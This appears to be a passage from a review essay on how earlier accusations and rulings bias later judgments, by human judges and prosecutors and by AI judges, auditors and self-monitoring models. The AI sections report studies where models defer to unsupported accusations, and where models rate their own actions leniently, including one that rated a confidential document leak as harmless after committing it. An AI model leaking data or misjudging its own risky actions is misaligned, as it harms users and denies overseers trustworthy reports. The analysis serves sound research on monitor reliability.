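An earlier ruling can also influence a later one without creating any suspicion. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges had to set the damages in a serious injury case. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because the damages supposedly fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the judges who had not ruled on the motion awarded $1,249,000. The likely cause is anchoring, the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards a number the person has just considered. So when judges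 decide differently after an earlier ruling, the reason may be a detail they read while making it, and a new judge who reads the same motion might be influenced just as much.

### Prosecutors before and after the charge

If deciding changes how people see the evidence, the change should appear only after the decision. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) tested this in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* by following 40 Swedish prosecutors through eight cases. The prosecutors either decided whether to arrest the suspect or learned of a colleague's decision. They rated the suspect's statement, some new and ambiguous evidence, and the evidence as a whole. They also decided whether to prosecute and what further investigation to order.

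The prosecutors were able to argue against their own suspicion before deciding whether to prosecute, and they were reasonably balanced while making that decision. After pressing charges, they leaned towards confirming guilt. Sixty law and psychology students given the same task leaned towards guilt at every stage when the suspect had been arrested.

The timing fits the idea that charging someone creates a commitment. But charging also changes a prosecutor's job from deciding whether there is a case to proving one in court, and the prosecutors may have been doing what they thought the new job required. The cases they charged were also the ones they had found convincing. The study does suggest that experienced people can keep an open mind about a suspect whom they or a colleague have already had arrested. Earlier decisions seem to differ in their effects, and the one that makes somebody responsible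 for winning the case may be the most harmful.

### Giving the prosecutor another story

Prosecutors may be most open-minded before they charge, so that would be the time to show them the suspect's side. In Austria and Germany, they usually decide from a police report, which contains a single, incriminating account. Three Austrian experiments, published in 2021, tested whether a written reply from the defence would change the decision. The 684 participants were current and former law students who played the role of prosecutor and then of judge.

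In the first case, police had found four stolen car radios under the bonnet of the suspect's car. Some participants also read a letter in which his lawyer argued that a thief had broken into several cars, failed to start the suspect's, and fled, leaving behind the radios he could not carry. The letter lowered the average rating of the suspect's guilt from 5.71 to 3.74 on a scale that ended at 7. However, it also contained new facts that any reader should take into account if they are true, such as that the suspect had the car's keys and that the car's own radio was missing.

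The later experiments used a robbery in an underpass and added a third group, whose letter only insisted that the suspect was innocent. In the last experiment, the researchers removed every hint of an alternative explanation from that letter.

| What participants read (last experiment) | Would charge | Would convict |
|---|---|---|
| Police report only | 69.8% | 39.2% |
| Report and a claim of innocence | 56.1% | 26.8% |
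| Report and an alternative story | 46.3% | 17.0% |

The alternative story clearly worked better than no letter, but its advantage over the bare claim of innocence is less certain. Participants who read the story rated the suspect's guilt significantly lower. However, with 164 people in three groups, a ten-point difference in charging could easily be due to chance.

Like the experiments on the prosecution file, these experiments used invented cases with no true answer, so they can't show whether the charges became more accurate. A guilty suspect with a good lawyer can also submit a letter with a plausible story. If such letters work equally well for the guilty and the innocent, they only raise the threshold for charging.

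The experiments also tested the letter only on participants who had not yet decided anything, so the results don't show whether a prosecutor who has already charged someone would heed it.

### When Strasbourg lets a judge sit twice

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a trial by an impartial tribunal, so the European Court of Human Rights has had to decide which earlier rulings disqualify a judge. The court asks whether the judge was personally biased, which is rarely provable, and whether the circumstances give the accused a legitimate reason to fear bias.

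In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), one of a man's three trial judges had earlier been the investigating judge in his case. The Court had no reason to think this judge was personally biased, but still found a violation. The judge had questioned the accused and gathered evidence in a secret investigation, so he knew the file in detail before the hearing. The accused could reasonably fear that the judge had already formed an opinion and that it would strongly influence the other two. Barton raises the same risk in asking whether members of German panels who know the file dominate the rest.

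In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), the Court held that a judge who has ordered detention before the trial may normally sit at the trial, because asking whether there is reason to suspect someone is different from asking whether that person is guilty. But the presiding judge in this case had repeatedly relied on a provision that required a "particularly confirmed suspicion", which meant he had to be satisfied that guilt was already very clear. The Court thought this left little difference between the two questions, and found a violation.

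The Court applied the same reasoning in *Nortier v. the Netherlands* (1993) and this time found no violation. The juvenile judge who tried the boy had ordered his detention several times, but those orders had required only serious indications that he had committed the offence.

The rule therefore depends on how similar the first question was to the second. The Austrian students' answers offer some support for this rule, because many who would have charged the robbery suspect would not have convicted him on the same evidence. People can evidently act on a suspicion and still demand more proof before a verdict. But if the Swedish judges' own detention orders really did make the evidence look stronger to them, a difference between the legal questions may not protect the suspect enough. The Court was also deciding what an accused person may reasonably fear, and it did not need to find that the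 verdicts were wrong.

The same distinction applies to a model that checks another model's work. If the first pass only flags anything slightly doubtful, it leaves mostly open whether the suspicion is true, but having to write a confident finding of wrongdoing at that stage nearly settles the question.

### Why conviction rates cannot settle the question

In real courts, defendants who were detained before trial are often convicted more frequently than those who were not. This is not necessarily because judges defend their own detention orders. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Sentencing Outcomes*, Dominguez and Lazcano (2025) found that detention in Chile raised the probability of conviction from 53% to 76%, even though Chilean law requires the trial to be conducted by a different judge from the one who ruled on detention.

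Chilean courts assign detention hearings to judges in rotation, and some judges are stricter than others, so similar defendants have different chances of detention depending on whose turn it is. The researchers used those differences to estimate the effect of detention itself. Simply comparing detained defendants with released ones would not have isolated that effect, because the released defendants may have faced weaker evidence.

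The effect arose mainly because detained defendants were more likely to reach a sentencing trial. Other Chilean defendants can avoid one, for example by agreeing to compensate the victim. In the United States, *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018) found results consistent with another explanation, that detention weakens defendants' position in plea negotiations. Neither explanation requires a biased judge. A country that lets the same judge detain and try a defendant could have an equally large gap for the same reasons.

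Agencies that both accuse and judge raise a similar difficulty. At the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint against a company. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and makes a first decision, which either side can appeal to the commissioners. American constitutional law generally allows such arrangements. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on his licence.

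Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, pointed out in 2015 that the Commission had sided with its own staff in every such appeal for nearly twenty years, reversing the administrative law judge whenever the staff had lost.

An agency could have this record because it is biased or because it chooses its cases carefully. If commissioners issue complaints only when they are 90% sure of a violation, and their estimates are accurate, an unbiased panel should find a violation in about 90% of the cases. An agency that brought weak cases and dismissed half of them would look fairer, but it would put more innocent companies through a trial. Settlements also make the figures harder to interpret, because companies with hopeless cases tend to settle, which leaves the closer cases for judgment.

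The reversals are harder to explain by the selection of strong cases, because in those cases an official who had heard the witnesses found no violation. But the staff can choose which losses to appeal, and some of the disagreements may have been about what the law should prohibit rather than what the company did.

A better test would use turnover among commissioners. A case can last long enough for someone who voted to issue the complaint to decide it alongside someone who joined later. Both see the same record, so the strength of the case cannot explain a difference in their votes. The commissioners who voted for the complaint may still have been the ones who found it convincing, like the Swedish judges who ordered detention. Unanimous complaints would largely avoid that problem, because no commissioner who doubted the case would be left out of the comparison. Researchers would still have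 to account for political differences between earlier and later appointees.

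## AI judges that are told of an earlier suspicion

Researchers can put the same case before the same AI judge twice, once with an accusation and once without, which nobody can do with a human judge. They can give the AI work whose quality a test program can determine, record its ruling, then ask for a new ruling in a fresh context that differs only by a sentence about an earlier suspicion. Four studies from June to November 2026 did roughly this. Unlike a prosecution file, the accusation in these experiments can come without any evidence.

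### An accusation with no evidence behind it

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) is the purest test of this kind. Its AI judges decided whether another model had completed a task, such as moving records into a database, sorting files or fixing a bug. The judges could read the full log of the run and use tools to check the result, for example by querying the database. Test programs determined the correct verdicts.

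Each judge first ruled on about 980 runs without any hint. It then ruled again after reading a note that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no facts about the run. Both times, Brown and colleagues collected three rulings per run and used the majority. In the table, a false alarm means failing a successful run, and a miss means passing an unsuccessful one.

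| AI judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct passes turned into false alarms | Correct fails turned into misses | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 43% | 25% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 10% | 12% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 23% | 28% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 36% | 13% | 42% | 62.8% |

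Opus 4.7 (which the paper calls Opus 4.6 in places) was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6 gave up 21% of its correct verdicts when shown the note on three of the five sets of tasks. It seems almost unaffected across all five, but it had produced the runs in the other two, and models may favour their own work.

A false accusation usually did more harm than false praise. On the database tasks, judges reversed 61% of correct passes after a false accusation and 34% of correct fails after false praise. The bug-fixing tasks showed the opposite pattern (21% and 36%), and because they made up half of all runs, they obscure the overall pattern in the table. With those tasks excluded, all four judges reversed correct passes at a higher rate than correct fails.

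Some of these reversals would have happened without the note, because an AI judge can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If we look only at verdicts that were right the first time, every change is for the worse. Brown and colleagues did not report a second round without a note, but they did test a weaker note, from someone who had only skimmed the run and thought the agent might have got it wrong. After the weaker note, 8% of correct verdicts were reversed, compared with 26% after the expert's note. So even if the weaker note had no influence, chance would explain less than a third of the reversals that followed the expert's note.

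The judges had often found the right answer before they abandoned it. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge with the note confirmed that all 200 had arrived correctly, wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence", and failed the run. Three people read 97 reversals and classed 73% as cases like this, where the judge had the evidence for the right verdict but ruled against it. In 18%, the judge had searched less thoroughly than before, and in 9% it had made up a fact or a requirement.

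Brown and colleagues also found that the two Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts in the runs they investigated for longer. They conclude that asking these judges to look harder would not help. That doesn't follow, because the judges chose how long to investigate, and they probably both spend longer on difficult runs and change their minds about them more easily.

An expert's opinion is likely to be more persuasive than a flag from another model, which is what an AI judge would usually receive. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 received a note claiming that a failed run contained every error on a list, then marked which of those errors the run contained. When the note was attributed to a domain expert, Sonnet marked 80% of the errors it would otherwise have left unmarked, compared with 38% when the note was attributed to an earlier AI judge. The main experiment may therefore overstate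 the effect of an ordinary flag, though 38% is still a large effect for a note without evidence.

### Auditors that pass alarms on

An AI judge often has only other models' reports to go on. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with an AI agent that did its step and filed a report. Some episodes had a fault planted at one company, and each of these was paired with an otherwise identical episode without the fault. The agents were either GPT-4.1 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. A different model, Qwen3-30B, audited the reports and the initial paperwork, under instructions that left open whether there was a fault.

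| Episode | Auditor claims a fault (GPT-4.1 mini agents) | Auditor claims a fault (Claude Haiku 4.5 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Clean, but an agent raised an alarm | 34.6% | 74.7% |
| Clean, and every agent stayed silent | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The auditor missed about three fifths of the faulty episodes. When an agent had wrongly raised an alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents.

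The zeros in the last row cover 7,996 clean episodes. An auditor that only repeated some of the agents' alarms would get the same zeros. They would be impressive if the auditor also caught faults that the agents missed, but Arslan gives no separate figure for faulty episodes in which no agent raised an alarm.

The auditor's results on clean and faulty episodes aren't directly comparable. Every clean episode in the second row had an alarm, whereas Arslan drew the faulty ones at random, whether or not an agent had noticed anything. This may partly explain why, with the Claude agents, the auditor seems more likely to claim a fault in a clean episode than in a faulty one. Suppose the Claude agents raised an alarm in half of the faulty episodes and the auditor claimed a fault only in those. The auditor would then have upheld about 81% of the correct alarms and 75% of the mistaken ones, which would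 make it nearly useless as a check. The real share of faulty episodes with an alarm could be higher or lower, so we can't tell how well the auditor separates correct alarms from mistaken ones.

An auditor's own instructions can also introduce an accusation. In an earlier run, Arslan's prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor accepted this in 62% and 83% of the clean episodes in which every agent had stayed silent. Arslan attributes this to compliance with the prompt and draws no conclusion from it about how often auditors invent faults. The result is still a reason for caution when asking an AI judge to "find the fault" in a log that may not contain one.

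### Whether the threshold moves or discrimination suffers

To test whether an accusation only lowers an AI judge's threshold, researchers need to attach it to both good and bad items. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* with 435 pieces of C and C++ code that contained a security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. They gave eight models the code either with no label or with a statement that an automated analysis had marked it SAFE or VULNERABLE. The table shows three of the models, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

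| Model | Label | Misses | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SAFE | 39% | 51% | 0.25 |
| | None | 27% | 63% | 0.27 |
| | VULNERABLE | 11% | 84% | 0.26 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | SAFE | 72% | 23% | 0.16 |
| | None | 48% | 49% | 0.07 |
| | VULNERABLE | 31% | 68% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | SAFE | 10% | 89% | 0.10 |
| | None | 10% | 86% | 0.21 |
| | VULNERABLE | 19% | 78% | 0.12 |

The label greatly shifted Sonnet 4.6's threshold for flagging code but did not change how well it told the two kinds of code apart. GPT-5.2 flagged less code of both kinds when given the accusation. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the supposed author of the code and the wording of the task. Across all these cues, detections and false alarms rose and fell together almost one for one.

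However, a d′ of 0.27 is close to guessing, so the label could hardly have reduced these models' discrimination. The ten-word limit on their explanations also gave them little chance to use whatever discrimination they had. The experiment shows that a label can move the threshold of a judge that performs barely above chance, but a better judge might respond differently.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were biased and were not making sensible use of the label. They reason that if a warning only made a model look more closely, false alarms on harmless code should not increase. But a model might also treat the label as evidence. A model that can hardly tell good code from bad would do well to trust a competent scanner. It would then flag harmless code more often when the labels had nothing to do with the truth, as was the case in this experiment, and the models could not have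 known this.

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used code from the same collection but gave the models cues they could verify. The cues were notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each note concerned a particular operation and the checks that protected it. The notes included a false assurance that the missing check was present on some flawed functions, and a false warning that the new check was missing on some repaired ones. Liu and Gao compared these false notes with true notes about the same operations.

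With one model, deepseek-chat, false assurances raised misses from 25% to 36%. False warnings unexpectedly lowered false alarms from 33% to 21%. After a warning, the model typically examined the line in question, found the check and cleared the function. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction and then tested seven newer models. False assurances moved verdicts on flawed code towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average, and false warnings moved verdicts on repaired code towards "safe" by 6 points.

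A threshold that simply follows the cue can't explain this, because the warnings would then have produced more accusations. The effect on discrimination is less clear. Deepseek-chat cleared more functions of both kinds, so its d′ was similar with true notes (about 1.1) and false ones (about 1.2). In the seven newer models, detections fell more than false alarms did, so their discrimination probably fell somewhat.

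The models' answers suggest why the two kinds of note worked differently. The deepseek-chat model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually check the assurances but hadn't done so. A warning that something is missing gives the model a reason to look for it, whereas an assurance suggests nothing is left to do. Two of the eleven configurations, qwen-plus and kimi-k2.6, did not dispute warnings more often than assurances.

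Brown and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with false accusations usually doing more damage than false praise. The specificity of the accusations may explain the difference. A model can refute a false claim that line 12 lacks a check by reading that line. The expert claimed only that some requirements were unmet, so a judge would have to show that the run met every requirement to refute it. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so testing this explanation would require attaching vague and specific accusations to the same items.

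The study by Brown and colleagues can't show whether the threshold moved, because their note always contradicted the judge. If a judge is right about three quarters of the time, such a note is wrong about three quarters of the time, and giving it weight will lower accuracy. Opus 4.7 gave up a larger share of its wrong verdicts than of its right ones. It may have noticed which notes were true, or its wrong verdicts may just have been closer calls and easier to reverse.

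### What a judge loses by ignoring the accuser

The note made most judges less accurate. Brown and colleagues tried to reduce its influence by adding one line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions, which warned that any earlier review might be unreliable and told the model to reach its own conclusion. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

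They stress this loss, and conclude that judges should learn to weigh an earlier verdict properly instead of ignoring it. Still, the one-line instruction looks worthwhile on their own figures. If a judge is right on 75 runs out of 100, the note without the instruction makes 13.5 correct verdicts wrong and corrects 7.5 wrong ones, which leaves 69 right. With the instruction, those numbers fall to 3.75 and 3, which leaves about 74 right. The instruction improves accuracy if the judge is right in more than about 58% of its disagreements with the accuser, and reduces it if the judge is right less often than that.

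Some of the lost corrections were also lucky. According to the models that classified them, in 29% of the corrections the judge had merely deferred to a note that happened to be true, and only a third came from a new and decisive check. In one such check, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, and the website blocked the judge from opening the list. The judge assumed the agent was right when it had no note, but when given the note it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was missing.

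Arslan tested a more selective remedy on a task in which the auditor knew there was a fault and had to identify where it began. Each agent's report contained its observations and a field for the suspected origin. Arslan deleted only that field, so the auditor could still see that an agent had raised an alarm and what it had observed.

| Agents | Did any agent name the true origin? | Auditor correct with the field | Auditor correct without it |
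|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

An auditor that picked one of the five possible companies at random would have been right 20% of the time. When the field was in place and no agent named the true origin, the auditor did much worse, because it nearly always chose a company that some agent had named.

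Whether to delete the field therefore depends on how reliable the agents are. On these figures, deletion improves the auditor's accuracy if the agents fail to name the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases. The GPT agents failed in 60% of cases, so deletion helped greatly. The Claude agents failed in 27%, and the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed. In a second simulation, of software delivery, deletion brought large gains when the agents were wrong and no detectable loss when they were right.

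These results concern naming the right culprit. Arslan did not report whether deleting the field would stop the auditor from upholding alarms about clean episodes. It might not, because the alarm itself stayed in the report.

Liu and Gao tried to keep the useful notes and remove only the false ones. A separate model call checked every claim against the code, and the judge saw which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy under true notes. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could have been due to chance. An earlier remedy, which presented the assurances as claims still to verify, had raised detection by 18 points on the functions used to select it. On new functions, the gain shrank to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The instruction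 that Brown and colleagues tested has not yet had a second test of this kind.

### Whether newer models resist better

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Shahriar and colleagues tested models ranging from LLaMA 3.3, which dates from 2024 and is the oldest in these studies, to Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. Arslan's agents and main auditor date from 2025. Brown and colleagues used two open-weight judges from 2025 and Claude judges from 2026. Liu and Gao tested the most recent versions, including one from July 2026.

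Within this range, greater ability did not reliably protect a judge. Opus 4.7 was the best judge in its group and lost the most. Among Liu and Gao's newer models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lost the most detections to false assurances, 19 points each. Arslan repeated the deletion test with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When no agent had named the true origin, they were right in 5% to 46% of episodes with the field and 25% to 77% without it. Sonnet 5 clearly did better than the original auditor, but with the GPT agents, GPT-5 recovered less than the original auditor had. A newer model might well resist a false accusation, but its developer would have to test that directly, because a high score on ordinary judging tasks doesn't predict it.

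### How far the comparison with human judges goes

The closest human parallel is the Swedish police officers who wrote more accusing questions after a colleague had apprehended the suspect. Like those officers, the AI judges in these studies had not accused anyone themselves, but most of them still moved towards somebody else's verdict. A separate model's judgment is therefore not independent if that model is also told of the accusation.

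Some AI judges also weighed evidence differently after the note, as Schünemann's inertia effect would predict. In one run that Brown and colleagues describe, the answer had to include a link to a film's cast page. It named the page in a footnote but did not include the address. Without the note, the judge accepted this in all three rulings. With the note, it saw the same footnote but failed the answer all three times. The 2022 German experiment found a similar but small effect in people.

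But the most common failure among the Claude judges differed from that of the file readers in Mannheim, who remembered the defence witness less well. The AI judge in the database example described the favourable evidence correctly and ruled against it anyway. This is not the inertia effect, because the judge acknowledged how strong the evidence was. GPT-5.2's reaction against the VULNERABLE label also has no counterpart in the human experiments described so far, none of which found that an accusation made people more lenient.

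An AI judge that behaves like a human one may do so for different reasons. Dissonance theory hardly applies to an AI judge in a fresh context because, unlike a model reviewing its own work, it has no earlier ruling to defend. Such a judge may defer because its training rewarded agreement with people, or because it treats a sentence in its instructions as a command. It may also reason, like the people who read about an unexplained detention, that the expert probably knew something missing from the log. Liu and Gao compare their results with automation bias, the human tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it, but they note that their data fit several explanations.

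Some evidence suggests that obedience plays a part. When Brown and colleagues put the same note in Sonnet 4.6's system prompt, where a developer's instructions normally go, the model marked 77% of the errors it would otherwise have left unmarked. It marked 43% of them when the note appeared as a remark in the log. However, a model would also treat the system prompt as its most reliable source of information, so the same difference could appear if the judge took the note as evidence rather than as an instruction.

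An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the judge how often the accuser had been right before and whether the accuser had seen anything beyond the log. A judge that treats the note as evidence should ignore an accuser that was right half the time and read the same log. If the judge still changes its verdict, information about the accuser's reliability won't be enough to correct it.

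## AI models that review their own work or their own accusation

The AI judges in those experiments were reacting to somebody else's accusation, but in practice a model often reviews its own output. Suppose someone asks the coding agent that deleted the branches whether the deletion was safe. If the agent favours its own earlier output, it will be too lenient and miss a bad step. If a monitoring model flags the deletion and then rules on its own flag, the same tendency would make it too severe, because it would favour upholding its accusation. Researchers have studied models' leniency toward their own actions in some detail, but they have barely tested whether models persist in their own accusations.

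### Rating one's own action

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own). Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this structure to test ten models. In the main experiments, a model wrote code or took another action, then rated how correct or risky that action was, either in the same turn or in reply to a follow-up question. For comparison, the model rated the same action in a fresh context, where it appeared in the user's turn. Because both ratings were of the same action, the comparison avoids the selection problem of the Swedish detention study.

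In one experiment, the models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems, and test programs determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the models distinguished working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of rating threshold, whereas a count of false alarms does.

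When GPT-5 rated patches it had written, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the turn that produced the patch. It therefore put about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 in the turn that produced the patch. If the ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

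GPT-5 became worse at telling its working patches from its failing ones because it rated the failing ones much more generously and the working ones only slightly more generously. A stricter threshold would not undo this, because the ratings had become less informative. But 0.99 is surprisingly high for predicting, without running the tests, whether a patch will pass them, so the loss could be larger or smaller on patches that are harder to judge.

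Other experiments found larger changes. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they had written it earlier in the conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after it had leaked the document. Equally large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. The insecure-patch experiment included only patches that followed a malicious instruction, so it shows leniency toward bad code but did not test how the models would treat good code.

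Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written a patch made little difference, typically less than half a point on the ten-point scale. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that describing the same earlier work as a search agent's own or as someone else's had no detectable effect on how readily the agent changed strategy. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model's output appearing in the conversation as its own turn, and not on any belief about who produced it.

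Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the risk of code had no consistent effect on the bias either.

Developers can also easily miss the bias in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on a fixed collection of other models' patches could therefore conclude that the agent is reliable, then find it much less reliable on its own patches. Some developers prefer to ask the model a follow-up question because it can reuse computation from the earlier conversation. Khullar and colleagues think developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by moving the record and the action into a new context. They did not test long sessions with many steps, where an agent's earlier actions might influence its ratings more or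 less than they did here.

### Mistakes a model corrects only for others

A related experiment suggests that models often have the knowledge to correct a mistake but fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the model's own turn or into the user's message, then checked whether the model still reached the right answer. He defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the mistake is in the model's own turn:

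blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the mistake in the user's turn)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake is in its own turn instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message but only 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

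This figure overstates how much a model would lose by reviewing its own work, because nobody asked the models to review anything. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a correction, but a model can simply stop when the same sentence ends its own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples that rarely show self-correction. Models trained on long reasoning see many such corrections, so his average probably does not apply to them.

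Tsui also inserted mistakes that the models had not made themselves. When he presented models' real, uncorrected errors as coming from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is more relevant to whether a fresh context will catch a model's natural mistakes. A model that doesn't know enough to avoid a mistake usually won't know enough to notice it later, and copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge.

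### A fresh session or a second look

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared fresh and continuing sessions on a more ordinary reviewing task. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each piece, 150 in all, and the same model reviewed every piece under four conditions. The table gives precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors found) and F1, an average of the two that is low if either is low.

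| Review | Problems reported per piece | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, corrected for multiple comparisons), so these results favour a fresh session if someone wants a second review. But it was not reliably better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and its lead over a fresh session that was given the original request was also uncertain (p = 0.057).

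An earlier version of the paper reported that the fresh session came first in all three runs of the experiment, but Song later corrected this to the first run only. Song also excluded one run of single self-reviews because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the text was unedited model output. Including that run would have made all three comparisons significant. The remaining records also lack the models' raw output, and Song describes them as unverified.

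Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in fresh sessions were in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the program that matched findings to the Korean list of errors may have missed some correct findings written in English.

Even taken at face value, the results don't show the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. The model reported more problems in the session that had produced the work than in a fresh one. This may be because the errors were planted, so the model was not reviewing mistakes it had made in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be much weaker for work the model had not generated.

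### After repairing something else

Earlier work on a different item in the same session can also influence a review. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked models to check step-by-step solutions to math problems. Before some of the checks, the same model had already checked and repaired another solution in the same conversation. The table shows the results for one wording of the request.

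| Model | False alarms, no earlier episode | False alarms, after an episode | Misses, no earlier episode | Misses, after an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | 62.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The models became more lenient. To rule out an effect of conversation length, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also compared the checking episode with an unrelated exchange of similar length. Across three models and five wordings, the false alarm rate was always lower after the checking episode, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The threshold moved reliably, but any change in d′ was too small to detect.

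Ministral raised fewer false alarms when it had just found a fault, and fewer still if the earlier solution had contained a real error. The researchers could not identify a single cause, because different parts of the episode mattered for different models.

In this experiment the leniency was mostly useful. One researcher checked 50 of Ministral's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were wrong, not just strict. But a monitor looking for rare but dangerous actions might lose more from the extra misses. Not every model became more lenient. The researchers had excluded two Gemma models because no change of framing affected them, and one of these raised slightly more false alarms after the episode. A monitor that checks many logs in a single session may not apply the same standard throughout, and a fresh context for each log would avoid that.

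### Ruling on one's own accusation

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether making an accusation makes an AI judge more likely to uphold it. Such a test would need accusations known to be true or false. The model that made each accusation would rule on it in the same session and again in a fresh context, and a different model would also rule on it.

The closest study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), had models search a real codebase for security flaws and other faults. The model that reported a fault then reviewed its own report in a separate session, where it saw the report but not the earlier conversation. For twelve of the models, the researchers also investigated the withdrawn reports.

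The models had explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports. Later review classed 680 of these as real faults, 541 as false and 11 as uncertain. Many of the rejected reports duplicated ones the models had kept, so the figure of 680 overstates how many real faults the models lost. After the researchers removed duplicates, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed faults and lost 455, or about 10% of the total.

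The false accusations that the models upheld are more relevant to persistence. The published error rates for these twelve models imply that they upheld about 700 accusations that later review rejected or could not confirm. The models therefore withdrew roughly four in ten of their false accusations and one in ten of their true ones. That estimate is rough because the withdrawn reports include duplicates and some of the 700 accusations may be true. If it is about right, the models' review lowered the share of accusations that were false from about 22% to 15%, but they also withdrew some reports of real faults.

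Models differed greatly in how often they withdrew their own reports. In two runs, GPT-5.6 Sol withdrew only nine reports, six of which were correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash withdrew 209, of which at least 86 were correct. The instructions may have encouraged withdrawals, since they warned that models tend to see bugs everywhere and overrate their severity.

A model that misreads a piece of code once may also misread it in a fresh context, so upholding more than half of the false accusations isn't necessarily a sign of persistence. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. It reports on 167 cases in which AI reviewers had rejected a correct program and then reviewed it again. They rejected it again in 139 of those cases, or 83%.

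Researchers who sample a model repeatedly usually don't show it its earlier verdicts. If that was true of the second review, the reviewers repeated most of their false alarms without seeing that they had already made them. To show that having accused makes a model more severe, an experiment would have to find that the model upholds its false alarms even more often when its accusation is in the conversation. The experiment would also have to compare the two conditions on the same items, since the bug-finding study and this one used different code and different models.

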